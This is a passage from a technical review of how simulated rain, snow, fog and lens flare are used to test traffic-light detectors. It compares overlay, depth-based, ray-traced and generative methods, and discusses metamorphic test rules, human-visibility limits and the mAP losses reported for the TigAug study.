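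The second step adds the flakes. The function generates random values with an average of 0.2, doubles the size of the pattern and sets everything below 0.5 to zero, which leaves scattered blobs roughly two pixels wide. It smears them with a 25-pixel blur, then adds this layer and an upside-down copy of it to the image.

These simulated flakes only add light. Where a streak adds 0.2, the lamp pixel becomes (1.00, 0.63, 0.59), because red cannot go above 1. The lamp turns pink, but its light still contributes to the pixel. A real flake close to the camera would block that light and could cover the whole lamp, but a single simulated flake is too narrow to cover it. The flakes' size in pixels suited ImageNet-C's 224-pixel-wide photographs, but on a 1,280-pixel-wide road scene they are almost six times finer relative to the image.

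The table compares the overlays on the lamp and its housing.

| Overlay | Lamp (red, green, blue) | Housing | Difference in red |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Rain, one layer at 10% opacity | 0.95, 0.23, 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| Snow, between flakes | 0.99, 0.43, 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Fog, cloud value 0.5 | 0.65, 0.38, 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

Although fog and snow both have severity 2, fog removes far more of the difference between lamp and housing. A severity number only ranks versions of one effect, and the steps between them are uneven:

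| Severity | Fog: share of original differences left | Snow: share of the lamp's colour differences left, before flakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 80% |
| 2 | 33% | 70% |
| 3 | 29% | 70% |
| 4 | 29% | 65% |
| 5 | 25% | 55% |

Even the mildest fog removes 60% of the image's contrast, and severities 3 and 4 differ only in how patchy the fog is. Snow is heavier at severity 3 than at severity 2 only because of its flakes. Lu and colleagues tested one severity of each, the same one as in their anonymous 2023 draft, so their results cannot show how quickly a detector gets worse as fog or snow thickens.

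According to PyPI, the package is for testing networks on image damage they were not trained on, not for producing training images. Lu and colleagues used their altered images for both testing and training.

### Lens flare

Lu and colleagues added lens flare to photographs in Adobe Photoshop. They automatically adjusted each photograph's brightness and contrast, then placed one of the program's ready-made flare layers over it. They do not give the flare's position, strength or type, so another team could not reproduce these images from the description alone.

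They also don't describe any step for locating the sun or a headlight in the scene. Real flare comes from such a source, which usually affects the rest of the scene too, such as by casting shadows or causing glare on the road. A flare layer can put a bright burst in front of a building on an overcast day, and whether it covers the signal depends on where the layer happens to fall.

Ignoring distance matters less for lens flare than for rain, snow and fog, because the stray light arises inside the camera. A flare layer with the right position and brightness could therefore look fairly realistic without depth information.

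If a detector misses a light in the altered image, the cause could be the flare or the automatic adjustment of brightness and contrast. Running the detector on the adjusted photograph without the flare would separate the two effects.

TigAug aims for realism, according to its project site, but human reviewers judged at least 32% of the images unnatural for each of snow, fog and lens flare, compared with fewer than 10% for rain.

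### What overlays ignore

The most serious omission for fog is distance. Consider two signals in one photograph, 20 m and 80 m away, in fog with an optical range of 100 m. Real fog would transmit 55% of the light from the near signal and 9% from the far one. The severity 2 overlay keeps 33% for both, so it dims the near signal too much and the far one too little. In the test, a detector could therefore miss a near signal that it would find in real fog, or find a far signal that it would really miss.

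Overlays also treat a lamp like a painted red disc. A pixel value of 1, the maximum, may come from a lamp just bright enough to saturate the sensor or from one five times as bright. If fog lets through a third of the brighter lamp's light, that light is still 1.7 times what saturates the sensor, so a camera would still record 1. The overlay instead takes a third of the recorded value, which cuts the lamp's contribution to 0.33. This error is likely to be largest at night, when saturated lamps are most common. The fog overlay also draws no halo around the lamp.

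Even below the maximum, pixel values are not proportional to light, because ordinary image files store brightness on a compressed scale. A value of 0.5 represents only about a fifth of the light of a value of 1. Multiplying a pixel value by a third is therefore different from letting through a third of the light, even though the formulas look alike.

Drawing weather onto a photograph does not change the surfaces in the scene. Rain added to a sunny photograph leaves the road dry and the shadows sharp, without the reflections of red lamps in wet asphalt that could confuse a detector. Simulated snow leaves the roads bare and the signals clean, so it does not test the most severe case, a lamp covered by snow.

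Software that whitens surfaces without recognising objects can whiten the traffic light too. A function in the first imgaug module makes ordinary landscapes snowy by brightening every pixel whose lightness is below a threshold. With the settings in one of the documentation's examples, it would turn the red lamp pixel completely white, because the lamp's lightness is just under the threshold. The light would still be labelled red, but the image would no longer contain that colour. Lu and colleagues did not use this function.

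Their weather effects also do not include water or dirt on the glass in front of the camera. The ImageNet-C code has an effect for this called spatter, which imitates water at severities 1 to 3 and mud at 4 and 5. It draws water by adding a pale turquoise layer to the picture, which cannot reproduce the way a real drop bends light from elsewhere in the scene onto the sensor.

Finally, overlays have no continuity between video frames. The functions draw new random patterns for each image, so the streaks would jump about and the fog would change shape completely from one frame to the next. A tester can make the software repeat its random numbers, but then the streaks and fog stay fixed in the image, like marks on the lens. Neither matches real weather, in which snowflakes move between frames while the fog around a signal stays much the same.

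Drawing a new random pattern on each frame makes little difference to the four detectors that Lu and colleagues tested, because each processes one image at a time. It matters for a driving system that combines several frames, because the system could recover from simulated fog when a lighter patch landed on the signal.

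## What do depth-based, optical and generated weather images add?

An overlay puts the same fog over a signal 20 m away as over one 80 m away. Better simulations use the distance to each object, trace light through the weather, or rely on a neural network trained on pictures of real weather. All take more computing than an overlay, and most can still render a small, bright lamp incorrectly.

### Fog that thickens with distance

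*Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2017) added fog to Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs from pairs of cameras mounted side by side. The resulting dataset, Foggy Cityscapes, applies the transmission and airlight formula for daytime fog, calculating each pixel's transmission from its distance.

Suppose a photograph shows two red lamps, one 20 m away and the other 80 m away, each with a red value 0.85 higher than that of its housing. The table shows how much of that difference remains at the five fog densities of Foggy Cityscapes and under the severity 2 overlay from *TigAug*.

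| Fog | Difference in red at 20 m | Difference in red at 80 m |
|---|---|---|
| 600 m optical range | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| 300 m | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| 150 m | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| 100 m | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 50 m | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Overlay, severity 2 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The overlay degrades the near lamp almost as much as the 50 m fog does, but it degrades the far lamp less than the 150 m fog does. With a light grey airlight of 0.75, the 100 m fog turns the near lamp into (0.86, 0.42, 0.39), which is still clearly red, and the far lamp into (0.77, 0.70, 0.69), a grey with a faint pink tint.

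All this depends on knowing the distance to every pixel. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two cameras' images, and the software calculates distance from this shift, which is larger for nearer objects. The calculated distances have many errors and gaps. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore discard any pixel whose colour doesn't match in the two images, then divide the photograph into about 2,048 patches of similar colour. They fit a flat surface to each patch that has enough good measurements. If a patch has too few, they use the surface of a nearby patch of similar colour. Finally, they smooth the transmission with a filter designed to follow the edges in the photograph.

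These patches are large compared with a traffic light. A Cityscapes photograph has about two million pixels, so a patch averages about 1,000 pixels, while the median light in the Bosch training set covers about 160. A small signal could end up in the same patch as the building behind it. If a signal 20 m away were given the building's depth of 80 m, its transmission in the 100 m fog would fall from 55% to 9%.

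A later method in *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) uses the outlines of recognised objects to keep such edges sharper. It also reduces a fault in Foggy Cityscapes that lets colour patterns in the photograph leak into the transmission. This fault could particularly affect a lit lamp, because the lamp is a bright disc on a dark housing at the same distance. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) avoids both problems by adding fog to computer-generated streets, where every distance is known exactly.

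Fog drawn on a photograph of a sunny street looks wrong because the sharp shadows remain. Sakaridis and colleagues kept only 550 of 3,475 carefully labelled photographs, those with an overcast sky and a usable sample of sky colour. Foggy Cityscapes would need further labelling to test the reading of signals, because its bounding boxes cover only people and vehicles, and its pixel labels mark traffic lights without giving their state.

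A tester can add fog to a single-camera dataset by estimating distances from each photograph. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) does this with a network called Depth Pro, which takes 1.1 seconds per image and about 12 GB of graphics memory. Its distances are off by about 15% on average. In the 100 m fog, a lamp at 50 m that the network places 15% too close would get a transmission of 28% instead of 22%.

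A method that also used lidar was about three times as accurate, but it took nearly 26 seconds per image and placed the sky only 40 to 50 m away. At that distance, about a quarter of the clear sky's colour would show through the 100 m fog. Many signals appear against the sky, so this error would change the background around them in the detector's input.

The colour of the airlight matters most for distant lamps. At a transmission of 9%, the fog supplies 91% of the mix, so even a slight tint can outweigh the remaining red. Sampling the colour from a clear sky gives bluish fog. Mohamed and Huang measured more than 2,000 photographs of real fog and instead used a neutral grey between about 0.64 and 0.86. People preferred their images to those of an established method in 93% of 440 comparisons.

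### Treating the lamp as a light

Even with accurate distances, the fog formula dims a saturated lamp too much because, like an overlay, it starts from the recorded pixel value. It also leaves out the lamp's halo and assumes the same airlight everywhere, which Sakaridis and colleagues note is generally valid only in daytime.

Ben-Daoued, Duthon and Bernardin (2023), in *SWEET*, compared the formula with a simulator that traces light through the fog. SWEET traces each ray backwards from the camera and draws a random distance to the next droplet, using the same exponential law that governs transmission. The droplet absorbs the ray or sends it in a new direction, with probabilities that depend on droplet sizes. The ray continues until it reaches a light source or is absorbed, and the average over millions of rays gives the image.

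SWEET and the formula differed most at night. In a street scene with an optical range of 20 m, SWEET preserved most of a white lamp's brightness and surrounded it with a halo that faded gradually, while the formula almost erased the lamp. In one daytime scene, the formula left two pedestrians partly visible when SWEET hid them completely, but in another it hid a car that SWEET showed. A detector's score under the formula could therefore be too high or too low.

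SWEET is probably more realistic than the formula, because real photographs of a foggy motorway had softened edges like SWEET's, while the formula left edges sharp. But the motorway was a different scene from the simulated streets, so the photographs are better evidence for SWEET's blur than for the exact brightness it gives a lamp. *A Comparative Review of the SWEET Simulator* later checked SWEET against other simulators, using a light source in a simple foggy scene.

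The main obstacle is that SWEET needs a complete three-dimensional model of the street and cannot start from a photograph. The 2023 version also had only matt surfaces without textures. Tracing 10 million rays, only about 11 per pixel at the Bosch dataset's image size, took two to three seconds on an ordinary graphics card. At the same speed, 1,000 rays per pixel would take three to five minutes.

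Other simulators model more of the camera and the lights. *SynFog* (2024) traces light from several sources through fog and then simulates an image sensor, including its noise. *ISETHDR* (2024) simulates night driving scenes whose brightness can exceed what an ordinary image file can hold. It gives headlights, brake lights and street lights a visible glowing surface and a beam angle. A traffic lamp modelled this way could saturate the sensor as a real one does.

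Light sources can also be added to real video. *AutoWeather4D* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) estimates the distance, surface direction and material of everything in a driving clip, then calculates how fog scatters light from nearby lamps. Adding fog takes about 171 seconds per clip, plus 128 seconds to identify objects. The software looks for street lights and cars as light sources but not traffic signals, so a signal has no halo even when the street light beside it does.

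### Snow and rain with depth

von Bernuth, Volk and Bringmann, in *Simulating Photo-realistic Snow and Fog on Existing Images for Enhanced CNN Training*, place snowflakes inside a rebuilt scene. Their software turns every pixel of a photograph into a small coloured square at the right distance, so that from the camera's position the squares reproduce the photograph exactly. It then fills the space in front of the camera with flakes. A flake in front of a signal covers part of it, and a flake behind the signal stays hidden.

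The snowfall rate determines the number and size of the flakes, and gravity, wind and the vehicle's speed determine their motion. To blur the flakes, the software draws the scene at 30 moments within one exposure and averages the results. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 23 cm in the default exposure of a sixtieth of a second, while a flake falls less than 2 cm. Most of the blur therefore comes from the vehicle's motion, which *TigAug*'s snow overlay leaves out.

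By the paper's formulas, though, the flakes would rarely hide a lamp. In heavy snowfall, equivalent to 5 mm of melted snow per hour, the average flake would be 0.9 mm wide, and only about one in 66,000 would reach 1 cm. The size formula comes from older measurements of the water drop that each flake melts into, which is several times narrower than a fluffy flake. The paper also gives the average mass of a flake as 0.2 g, the mass of a water drop 7 mm across. Real flakes typically weigh a few milligrams, so a simulation that used 0.2 g would contain far too few of them. The figure may be a misprint, but anyone who reuses the method should check it.

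von Bernuth and colleagues also add fog, with a separate β for red, green and blue. They found that tiny errors in distance caused obvious bright or dark spots, and concluded that simulated fog would stay inconsistent until distance maps improved. Flakes are less sensitive to such errors, because the distance of the background decides only whether a flake is in front of it.

For rain, Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, separate the drops that a camera can distinguish from those it cannot. Even in a downpour of 50 mm per hour, they calculated that only 1.24% of drops would appear larger than a pixel. The rest act like thin fog, with a transmission that depends on the rainfall rate R in mm per hour and the distance d in kilometres:

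t = exp(−0.312 × R^0.67 × d)

At 50 mm per hour, this gives 92% for the lamp at 20 m and 71% for the one at 80 m. One layer of *TigAug*'s rain keeps about 90% at either distance, so it is about right for the near lamp but too weak for the far one.

A physics simulator then calculates the path of each larger drop. The software has 20 stored images of streaks, each in ten versions because drops wobble as they fall. It picks the best match and stretches it along the path. A drop gathers light from a field of view 165 degrees wide, more than the photograph contains, so the software has to estimate the surroundings. It weights the light that passes through the drop at 94% and reflected light at 6%. It also makes each streak opaque in proportion to the share of the exposure during which the drop was there, so fast drops stay nearly transparent.

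Human raters found the rain from an earlier version of the method, in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019), more realistic than other simulated rain. But the method leaves the road dry and the sky unchanged. Tremblay and colleagues therefore tried a hybrid, in which a neural network first makes the scene look wet and gloomy and the physics-based renderer then adds the drops. The network makes the picture more convincing but also redraws the traffic lights.

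Snow on surfaces is even harder to simulate. Liu and colleagues add snow to upward-facing surfaces, which suits roads, roofs and the tops of signal visors. But a signal's lens is vertical, so their rule would miss the wind-packed snow that can hide a lamp for hours.

### Drops on the windshield and flare in the lens

*Development of An Effective Corruption-Related Scenario-Based Testing Approach for Robustness Verification* adds raindrops to the view of a camera behind a simulated windshield. The researchers recorded city and motorway scenes in the driving simulator Virtual Test Drive, then applied nine kinds of weather and camera fault at several strengths. The drops were 1.8 to 2.3 mm across, and the rainfall was 20 to 50 mm per hour.

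The researchers also measured how similar the faults were, to drop redundant tests. Fog and falling rain were grouped together, while drops on the windshield formed a separate group in both city and motorway scenes. A detector that copes with simulated fog may therefore still fail with water on the windshield. The drops lowered detection scores much less than dense fog did, but those scores cover objects in general, most of which are far larger than a traffic light.

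The most realistic lens flare comes from a real lens. In *How to Train Neural Networks for Flare Removal* (2021), Wu and colleagues photographed a bright light in a dark room to capture the reflections inside a camera. They simulated the streaks and haze caused by dust and scratches by modeling how light waves pass through a dirty lens opening. Flare7K, a 2022 collection for night photographs, contains 7,000 flare images generated with artists' software to resemble real ones. Both projects aimed to train flare-removal software, but a tester could use the same images to add flare to photographs of traffic lights.

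Flare is extra light, so it should be added to the light in the scene, not to the compressed values in an image file. If a grey haze adds a fifth of the sensor's maximum, the lamp from the earlier examples, (0.95, 0.15, 0.10), becomes about (1.00, 0.50, 0.49), and its housing rises from 0.10 to 0.49. Adding 0.20 directly to the pixel values would raise the housing only to 0.30, so the lamp would stand out too much. A flare pattern captured with one lens may also not suit a vehicle's camera, because ghost spots vary between lenses.

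### Does a generated image keep the lamp's colour?

Neural networks can change a whole scene at once, including the sky, the shadows and the wetness of the road. DeepRoad, a testing tool from 2018, did this with a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. It turned clear road scenes into snowy and rainy ones and checked whether driving software still chose about the same steering angle. A smudged traffic light hardly mattered in that steering test. In a test of signal recognition, however, if the generator turns a red lamp green, the label becomes false and a detector that correctly reports green is marked wrong.

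Most newer generators use diffusion. They start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a text description and often by maps of the original scene. *AtteConDA* (Noguchi, 2026) uses three maps, which give the type of object at each pixel, its distance from the camera and the edges in the scene. These maps can keep a traffic light in place, but none of them contains its colour. Unless the text gives the signal's state, the generated light may not match the original.

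Another obstacle is that Noguchi generates images of 512 by 512 pixels, which limits detail in small, distant objects. Shrinking a Bosch photograph to a width of 512 pixels would reduce the median light's width from 8.6 pixels to 3.4. Generators of this type also usually work on a compressed grid in which each cell represents 8 by 8 pixels, so the light would be less than half a cell wide.

Generators can change the appearance of traffic signals. *Zero-shot Synthetic Video Realism Enhancement via Structure-aware Denoising* (2025) examined systems that make simulator video look real. One, VACE, often faded or blurred a light's colour, or turned a red light greenish. Another, Cosmos-Transfer1, kept the signal's shape but frequently showed the wrong colour. The researchers report that their own method preserved the colour, even at night and in fog, by using all the information in the original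 video. They had an interest in showing rivals' failures and selected the examples, so the comparison does not establish how often the errors occur. Newer versions of Cosmos-Transfer may do better.

Keeping a traffic light's colour can conflict with changing the weather. *HorizonComposer* (2026) describes changing the weather in the first frame of a clip, then using Cosmos-Transfer2.5 to spread the change to the remaining frames. The researchers gave the original clip's distances a weight of 0.9 and its appearance only 0.1. When they gave the appearance more weight, the output stayed too close to the original and did not take on the new weather. But distances do not record a signal's colour, which is part of its appearance.

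General checks on image quality may not catch a changed signal. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) generates rainy, snowy and foggy driving videos from detailed road maps and text, and an automatic reviewer rejected 3% of them for visible faults. The reviewer's instructions allow minor imperfections if the video still looks realistic, and a neatly drawn green light looks realistic even where the original was red. Liu and colleagues, whose method also ends with a generative step, measured how well vehicles kept their shape and appearance, which is weak evidence about an object a few pixels wide.

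*HorizonWeaver* (2026) has a more suitable check, which it uses for deliberate changes to a signal's colour and not for weather. A model that interprets images must find a plausible traffic light of the intended colour in the edited region, and the edges must remain similar to those in the original. A tester could apply the same check to generated weather by requiring the light to keep its original colour. The edge threshold would need to be set carefully, because realistic fog also weakens edges, and a strict threshold would reject the dim signals that make the hardest fair tests.

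## How can a test tell that a detector is wrong, and when is the test unfair?

Suppose a person has labeled a test photograph of a traffic light "red". If software then adds fog to the photograph, the new image has no label of its own. The tester can reuse the original label, but it is fair to expect the detector to answer "red" only if the signal is still readable through the fog.

Software engineers call this kind of difficulty the oracle problem. *Validating Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, 2025) defines an oracle as a mechanism for checking whether a program's output is correct for any given input. For many programs, such a mechanism is difficult or impossible to find.

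Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by comparing the program's outputs for related inputs. It uses a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. *DeepRoad* (2018) gives the general form:

p(f(i)) = g(p(i))

Here p is the program, i is the input, f is the change to the input and g is the matching change to the output. If p calculates sines, f and g can both reverse the sign, because sin(−i) = −sin(i). A tester can run the program on 1.3 and −1.3 and compare the results without knowing the sine of either number. If one result is not the negative of the other, the program has a fault.

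Passing the test does not prove that the program works. A program that returns 0 for every input satisfies the sine rule. Similarly, a traffic light detector that never detects anything gives the same output in fog as in clear air.

### From steering angles to signal colours

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, were among the first to test driving software this way. They took three neural networks that calculate a steering angle from camera images, and added fog and rain to the images with Photoshop filters. A car should steer about the same way along a foggy road as along a clear one. But several slightly different angles can all be safe, so Tian and colleagues had to choose a tolerance. They accepted an angle if:

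(labelled angle − angle in the altered image)² ≤ λ × average squared error on the original images

A larger λ allows larger errors. With λ = 5 and the average error given for Chauffeur, one of the three networks, the limit is nearly 14 degrees. This assumes that the average error uses the network's output scale, on which 1 means 25 degrees.

The number of failures depends heavily on λ. When Tian and colleagues raised it from 1 to 10, failures fell from 9,018 to 2,801 in fog and from 6,133 to 63 in rain. In *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Luu and colleagues later tested Chauffeur with 75 relations, some of which added vehicles or changed the road surface. On average, 37.8% of the tests broke a relation at the strictest threshold (0.01), compared with 7.3% at 0.05.

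Some violations are false alarms. If software rotates a photograph by 30 degrees, the right steering angle may change too. Tian and colleagues therefore ignored a simple change, such as a rotation, if it raised a network's average error too much. They did not apply this filter to fog and rain, because they assumed that neither changes the right steering angle. They then looked through the 6,339 failures reported at λ = 5 and judged 130 to be false alarms, including 34 in fog and 23 in rain. They describe this check as subjective and approximate.

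A signal state needs no such tolerance, because a detector that reports green for a red light is wrong. In *Metamorphic Testing for Traffic Light Recognition in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), Bai and colleagues changed the colour of the lamps, so if a red lamp became green, the detector's output should have changed from red to green. According to Lu and colleagues, this was the only earlier work that automatically generated traffic light images for testing, and it changed only colour. Bai's team painted each bulb a single flat colour. TigAug instead shifts the hue, which keeps the lamp's shading, and turns the signal upside down so that red stays at the top.

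### TigAug's rule

For weather, Lu and colleagues use a simple rule: adding rain, snow, fog or lens flare to a photograph should leave the detected positions and states unchanged. In symbols, for every photograph i and every weather effect τ:

E{ m[i], m[τ(i)] }

Here m[i] is the detector's output for the original photograph, m[τ(i)] is its output for the altered one, and E tests whether the two outputs count as equal. For a colour change, the rule becomes E{ τ(m[i]), m[τ(i)] }, because the expected output must change in the same way as the photograph.

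The formula compares two outputs for one photograph, but Lu and colleagues base E on mAP, which compares a detector's outputs with the hand-made labels over a whole dataset. Their published result is therefore the difference between the mAP for the original images and the mAP for the altered ones. It does not show whether the detector broke the rule on any one image, and they do not say how large a fall in mAP would break it.

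A detector can get the same score in two tests even if many of its answers change. Suppose it reads 80 of 100 signals correctly in clear weather. In simulated rain, it misreads ten of those 80 but correctly reads ten others it had got wrong before. It still reads 80 correctly, so its mAP could stay the same even though 20 of its 100 answers changed.

Lu and colleagues show examples of detectors failing under weather and camera effects. The detectors missed lights, gave them the wrong state or mistook a car's rear light for a traffic light. But Lu and colleagues do not report how many images had each kind of failure.

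In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues use a simple rule for single images: a detector must find the same objects in an altered image as in the original. They tested YOLOv4 on a street photograph by adding noise too faint for people to see. The detector then labelled a sign as a traffic light and found a car it had missed before. Both changes break the rule, although the second is an improvement.

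Scoring against labels avoids that problem because it credits the detector for finding the car. It also catches a detector that misreads a signal the same way in both images. But it works only if the copied labels are still fair.

### When nobody can see the light

Lu and colleagues asked graduate students to judge whether the altered LISA images looked natural, without telling them what the software had changed. Two students started with a pilot of 6,000 images, and a third joined the discussion when they disagreed. After three more rounds, their agreement reached 0.845 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The two students then sorted the remaining images. The work took two person-months for roughly 360,000 images, or only a few seconds per image.

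The students judged an average of 27.9% of the images unnatural across the twelve kinds of change. The figure was under 10% for rain and between 32% and 56% for each of snow, fog and lens flare. In many of the rejected snow and fog images, the snow or fog obscured the traffic lights so much that people could not recognise them either. Most of the rejected flare images were night scenes, which Lu and colleagues plan to leave out in future.

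An image can look unnatural and still be a fair test. If a flare looks out of place at night but the red lamp is clearly visible, "red" is still the right answer. A detector that misses the lamp has made a real mistake, though perhaps one it would never make on a road. A natural-looking fog image can be unfair, because real fog often hides signals completely.

The students judged how natural the images looked, not whether they could tell what the traffic lights were showing. Someone looking at a foggy street might not realise it had a traffic light, so some images with hidden lights may have passed the check. A more direct test would show people where each light is and ask them to name its state.

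The severity 2 fog overlay keeps about a third of the original contrast, so a bright lamp usually remains visible but a faint one may not. If a distant lamp's red value is only 0.15 higher than its housing's, the overlay reduces the difference to 0.05, which the cloud pattern can easily hide.

When Lu and colleagues removed the unnatural images, the YOLOv5 detectors they had trained only on ordinary images lost less mAP, and they say YOLOX gave similar results. Some of the 39.8% average loss therefore came from images that people had rejected. The students did not check the Bosch images, so the Bosch results still include any images that hide the light.

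A hypothetical example shows how much hidden lights can matter. A detector finds 900 of 1,000 lights in clear weather. Simulated fog then makes 300 of the 1,000 lights impossible for anyone to see, and the detector finds 500 of the remaining 700.

| Lights counted | Found in clear weather | Found in fog |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 90% | 50% |
| The 700 that people can still see | 97% | 71% |

The clear-weather figure for the 700 lights assumes that the detector originally found 679 of them. That figure would probably be above 90%, because fog tends to hide the small, faint lights that are hard to find in any weather. A tester who removes images from the foggy set should therefore remove the same images from the clear set before comparing scores. Lu and colleagues do not describe doing this.

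### Should a test include hidden lights?

Lu and colleagues suggest that there is little point in asking a model to detect a light that people cannot recognise. If the image no longer contains the lamp's colour, a detector that answers "red" is guessing, because it would give the same answer if the lamp were green. Counting the guess as correct would reward the detector for confidence without evidence, which is dangerous in a vehicle.

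However, a vehicle will sometimes reach an intersection where fog or snow hides the signal, and it still has to act safely. Removing every image with a hidden signal would leave that situation untested. The test would also miss one of the worst possible errors, in which the detector confidently reports green when the hidden light is red.

Part of the disagreement is about what the test is for. A detector that returns an empty list when the light is invisible has not misread anything. But if the vehicle's other systems treat the empty list as an intersection without signals, the vehicle may drive through a red light. The image is therefore a fair test of the whole vehicle, even though it can't fairly test colour recognition.

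Testers can also run unrealistic tests and sort the failures afterwards. *Metamorphic Fuzz Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* describes simulated tests of Apollo in which obstacles could suddenly appear or disappear. The researchers then used metamorphic relations to separate genuine failures from false alarms. They recorded a genuine failure rate of 3.7%, and the Apollo team confirmed some of the faults. Similarly, a tester could repeat each failed fog test with thinner fog. If the detector still fails when people can easily read the signal, the failure is genuine.

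### Limiting severity to what people can see

A tester can also measure how much bad weather people can see through and require the detector to cope with the same amount. Hu, Salay and colleagues developed a method for this in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) and tried it on photographs with and without cars.

They first needed a scale for how much an image had changed. Parameters such as fog strength do not work well, because the same setting can ruin one photograph and barely affect another. They instead used visual information fidelity (VIF), an existing measure of how well an altered image preserves what a viewer could see in the original:

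visual change = 1 − VIF

The scale runs from 0 to 1. Hu and colleagues set the value to 0 if the change is invisible or makes the image clearer.

About 2,000 people then took part online. They saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose "car" or "not car". For each of eight kinds of change, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged each image. The researchers sorted the answers by how much the image had visually changed and looked for the point where people did significantly worse than on the originals.

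This gave two limits for each kind of change. For artificial frost, people's accuracy held up to a visual change of 0.84, and they kept giving the same answers up to 0.91. A detector therefore has to meet two requirements:

- Up to 0.84, its accuracy must be at least as high as on the original images.
- Up to 0.91, it must keep its original answers at least as often as it does when the change is tiny.

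The second requirement needs no labels, but a detector can meet it by repeating its mistakes.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some came close. ResNet50, a widely used network, was 99.57% accurate on the original photographs and 99.07% accurate with frost up to the human limit.

These limits do not apply directly to traffic lights, because the experiment did not include rain, snow, fog or lens flare, and a car usually fills far more of a photograph than a signal does. The limits also vary between image collections. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small, blurry photographs, the frost limit for accuracy was 0.61 instead of 0.84. Traffic lights would need their own trial, with images from the vehicle's camera.

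That trial would have to measure visual change around the signal, not over the whole image. Signals are so small that a snowflake could hide one completely and hardly affect a measure of the whole image.

Hu and colleagues chose a viewing time of a fifth of a second to make the comparison with a machine fair, but a driver approaching an intersection can watch the signal grow larger for several seconds. If the limit is based on brief glimpses, a detector could be excused for missing a light that most drivers would read correctly.

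A camera can also record more than a person can see. In fog with an optical range of 100 m, a bright red lamp 80 m away still differs in brightness from its housing by 0.08, or about 20 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Software may detect a difference that a person would overlook. The human limit is therefore best treated as a minimum requirement, and a detector that can read signals beyond it is better.

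### Accepting "unknown" as an answer

When a light is hidden, a tester can change the expected answer to "unknown" instead of leaving the image out. TigAug's rule does not allow for this. Its scoring would count "unknown" as a false positive and the hidden light as a false negative.

But a metamorphic relation does not have to require equal outputs. Liu and colleagues give the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two places. The distance from A to B must never be greater than the distance from A to C plus the distance from C to B. A weather rule could similarly allow a detector to go from "red" to "unknown" as fog thickens, but never from "red" to "green".

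Suppose a detector correctly reads a red lamp photographed from 80 m away in clear air, where the lamp's red value is 0.85 higher than its housing's. Fog with an optical range of 150 m reduces the difference to 0.17, or about 44 brightness steps. Fog with a range of 50 m reduces it to 0.007, which is less than two steps and easily lost in sensor noise. Suppose also that people in a trial can read the lamp in the 150 m fog but not in the 50 m fog.

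In the 150 m fog, TigAug's rule and the human limit both require "red", so a detector that misses the lamp or reports "green" has failed a fair test. "Unknown" is also a failure here, but a much safer one than "green".

In the 50 m fog, the rules give different results:

| Detector's answer | TigAug's rule | Human limit | "Unknown" expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Correct | Not scored | Wrong, but safe |
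| Green | Wrong | Not scored | Wrong and dangerous |
| No light | Wrong | Not scored | Wrong if a map shows a signal there |
| Unknown | Wrong | Not scored | Correct |

TigAug's rule accepts only "red", which the detector could not have determined from the image. The human limit excludes the image from the test, so the test doesn't count an answer of "green" as an error. Of the three rules, only expecting "unknown" both keeps the image and requires an answer that the image supports.

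The tester can check whether a report of "red" depended on the lamp's colour by changing the lamp to green and adding the same fog. If the detector reports "red" both times, it is not detecting the colour. A vehicle might be designed to treat any signal it cannot read as red so that it stops, but the test should not count this as recognition.

An "unknown" output makes more sense for a system with a map, such as Apollo or Autoware, than for the four detectors in TigAug. Without a map, a detector could reasonably output "unknown" for a snow-covered signal whose housing is still visible, but it has no basis for reporting a signal that is no longer visible at all.

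A tester also has to limit how often a detector may answer "unknown" when people can read the signal. Without that limit, a detector could pass every test in which the light is hidden by answering "unknown" to everything, and a vehicle relying on it would stop at every green light.

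## How much accuracy do detectors lose in simulated weather?

Lu and colleagues trained each of their four types of detector twice, once on LISA and once on Bosch, so their average loss of 39.8% covers eight detectors. They first removed duplicate images from both datasets and black-and-white images from Bosch. That left 36,265 LISA images with 109,475 labelled lights, and 10,300 Bosch images with 24,242 labelled lights. They split each dataset 4:1:1 into training, validation (checks during development) and test sets. The LISA test set had 6,166 images.

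All eight detectors were trained only on unaltered images. Lu and colleagues then compared each detector's mAP on the unaltered test images and on twelve altered versions of them. Four versions had rain, snow, fog or lens flare. Three imitated camera faults, namely overexposure, underexposure and motion blur. In the other five, the software recoloured, moved, duplicated, rotated or shrank the traffic lights.

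| Detector and dataset | mAP, unaltered images | Average mAP, all twelve changes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, LISA | 0.615 | 0.422 | 31.4% |
| YOLOX, LISA | 0.624 | 0.426 | 31.7% |
| Faster R-CNN, LISA | 0.459 | 0.212 | 53.9% |
| SSD, LISA | 0.315 | 0.168 | 46.7% |
| YOLOv5, Bosch | 0.283 | 0.163 | 42.4% |
| YOLOX, Bosch | 0.220 | 0.156 | 29.1% |
| Faster R-CNN, Bosch | 0.155 | 0.081 | 48.0% |
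| SSD, Bosch | 0.057 | 0.037 | 35.4% |

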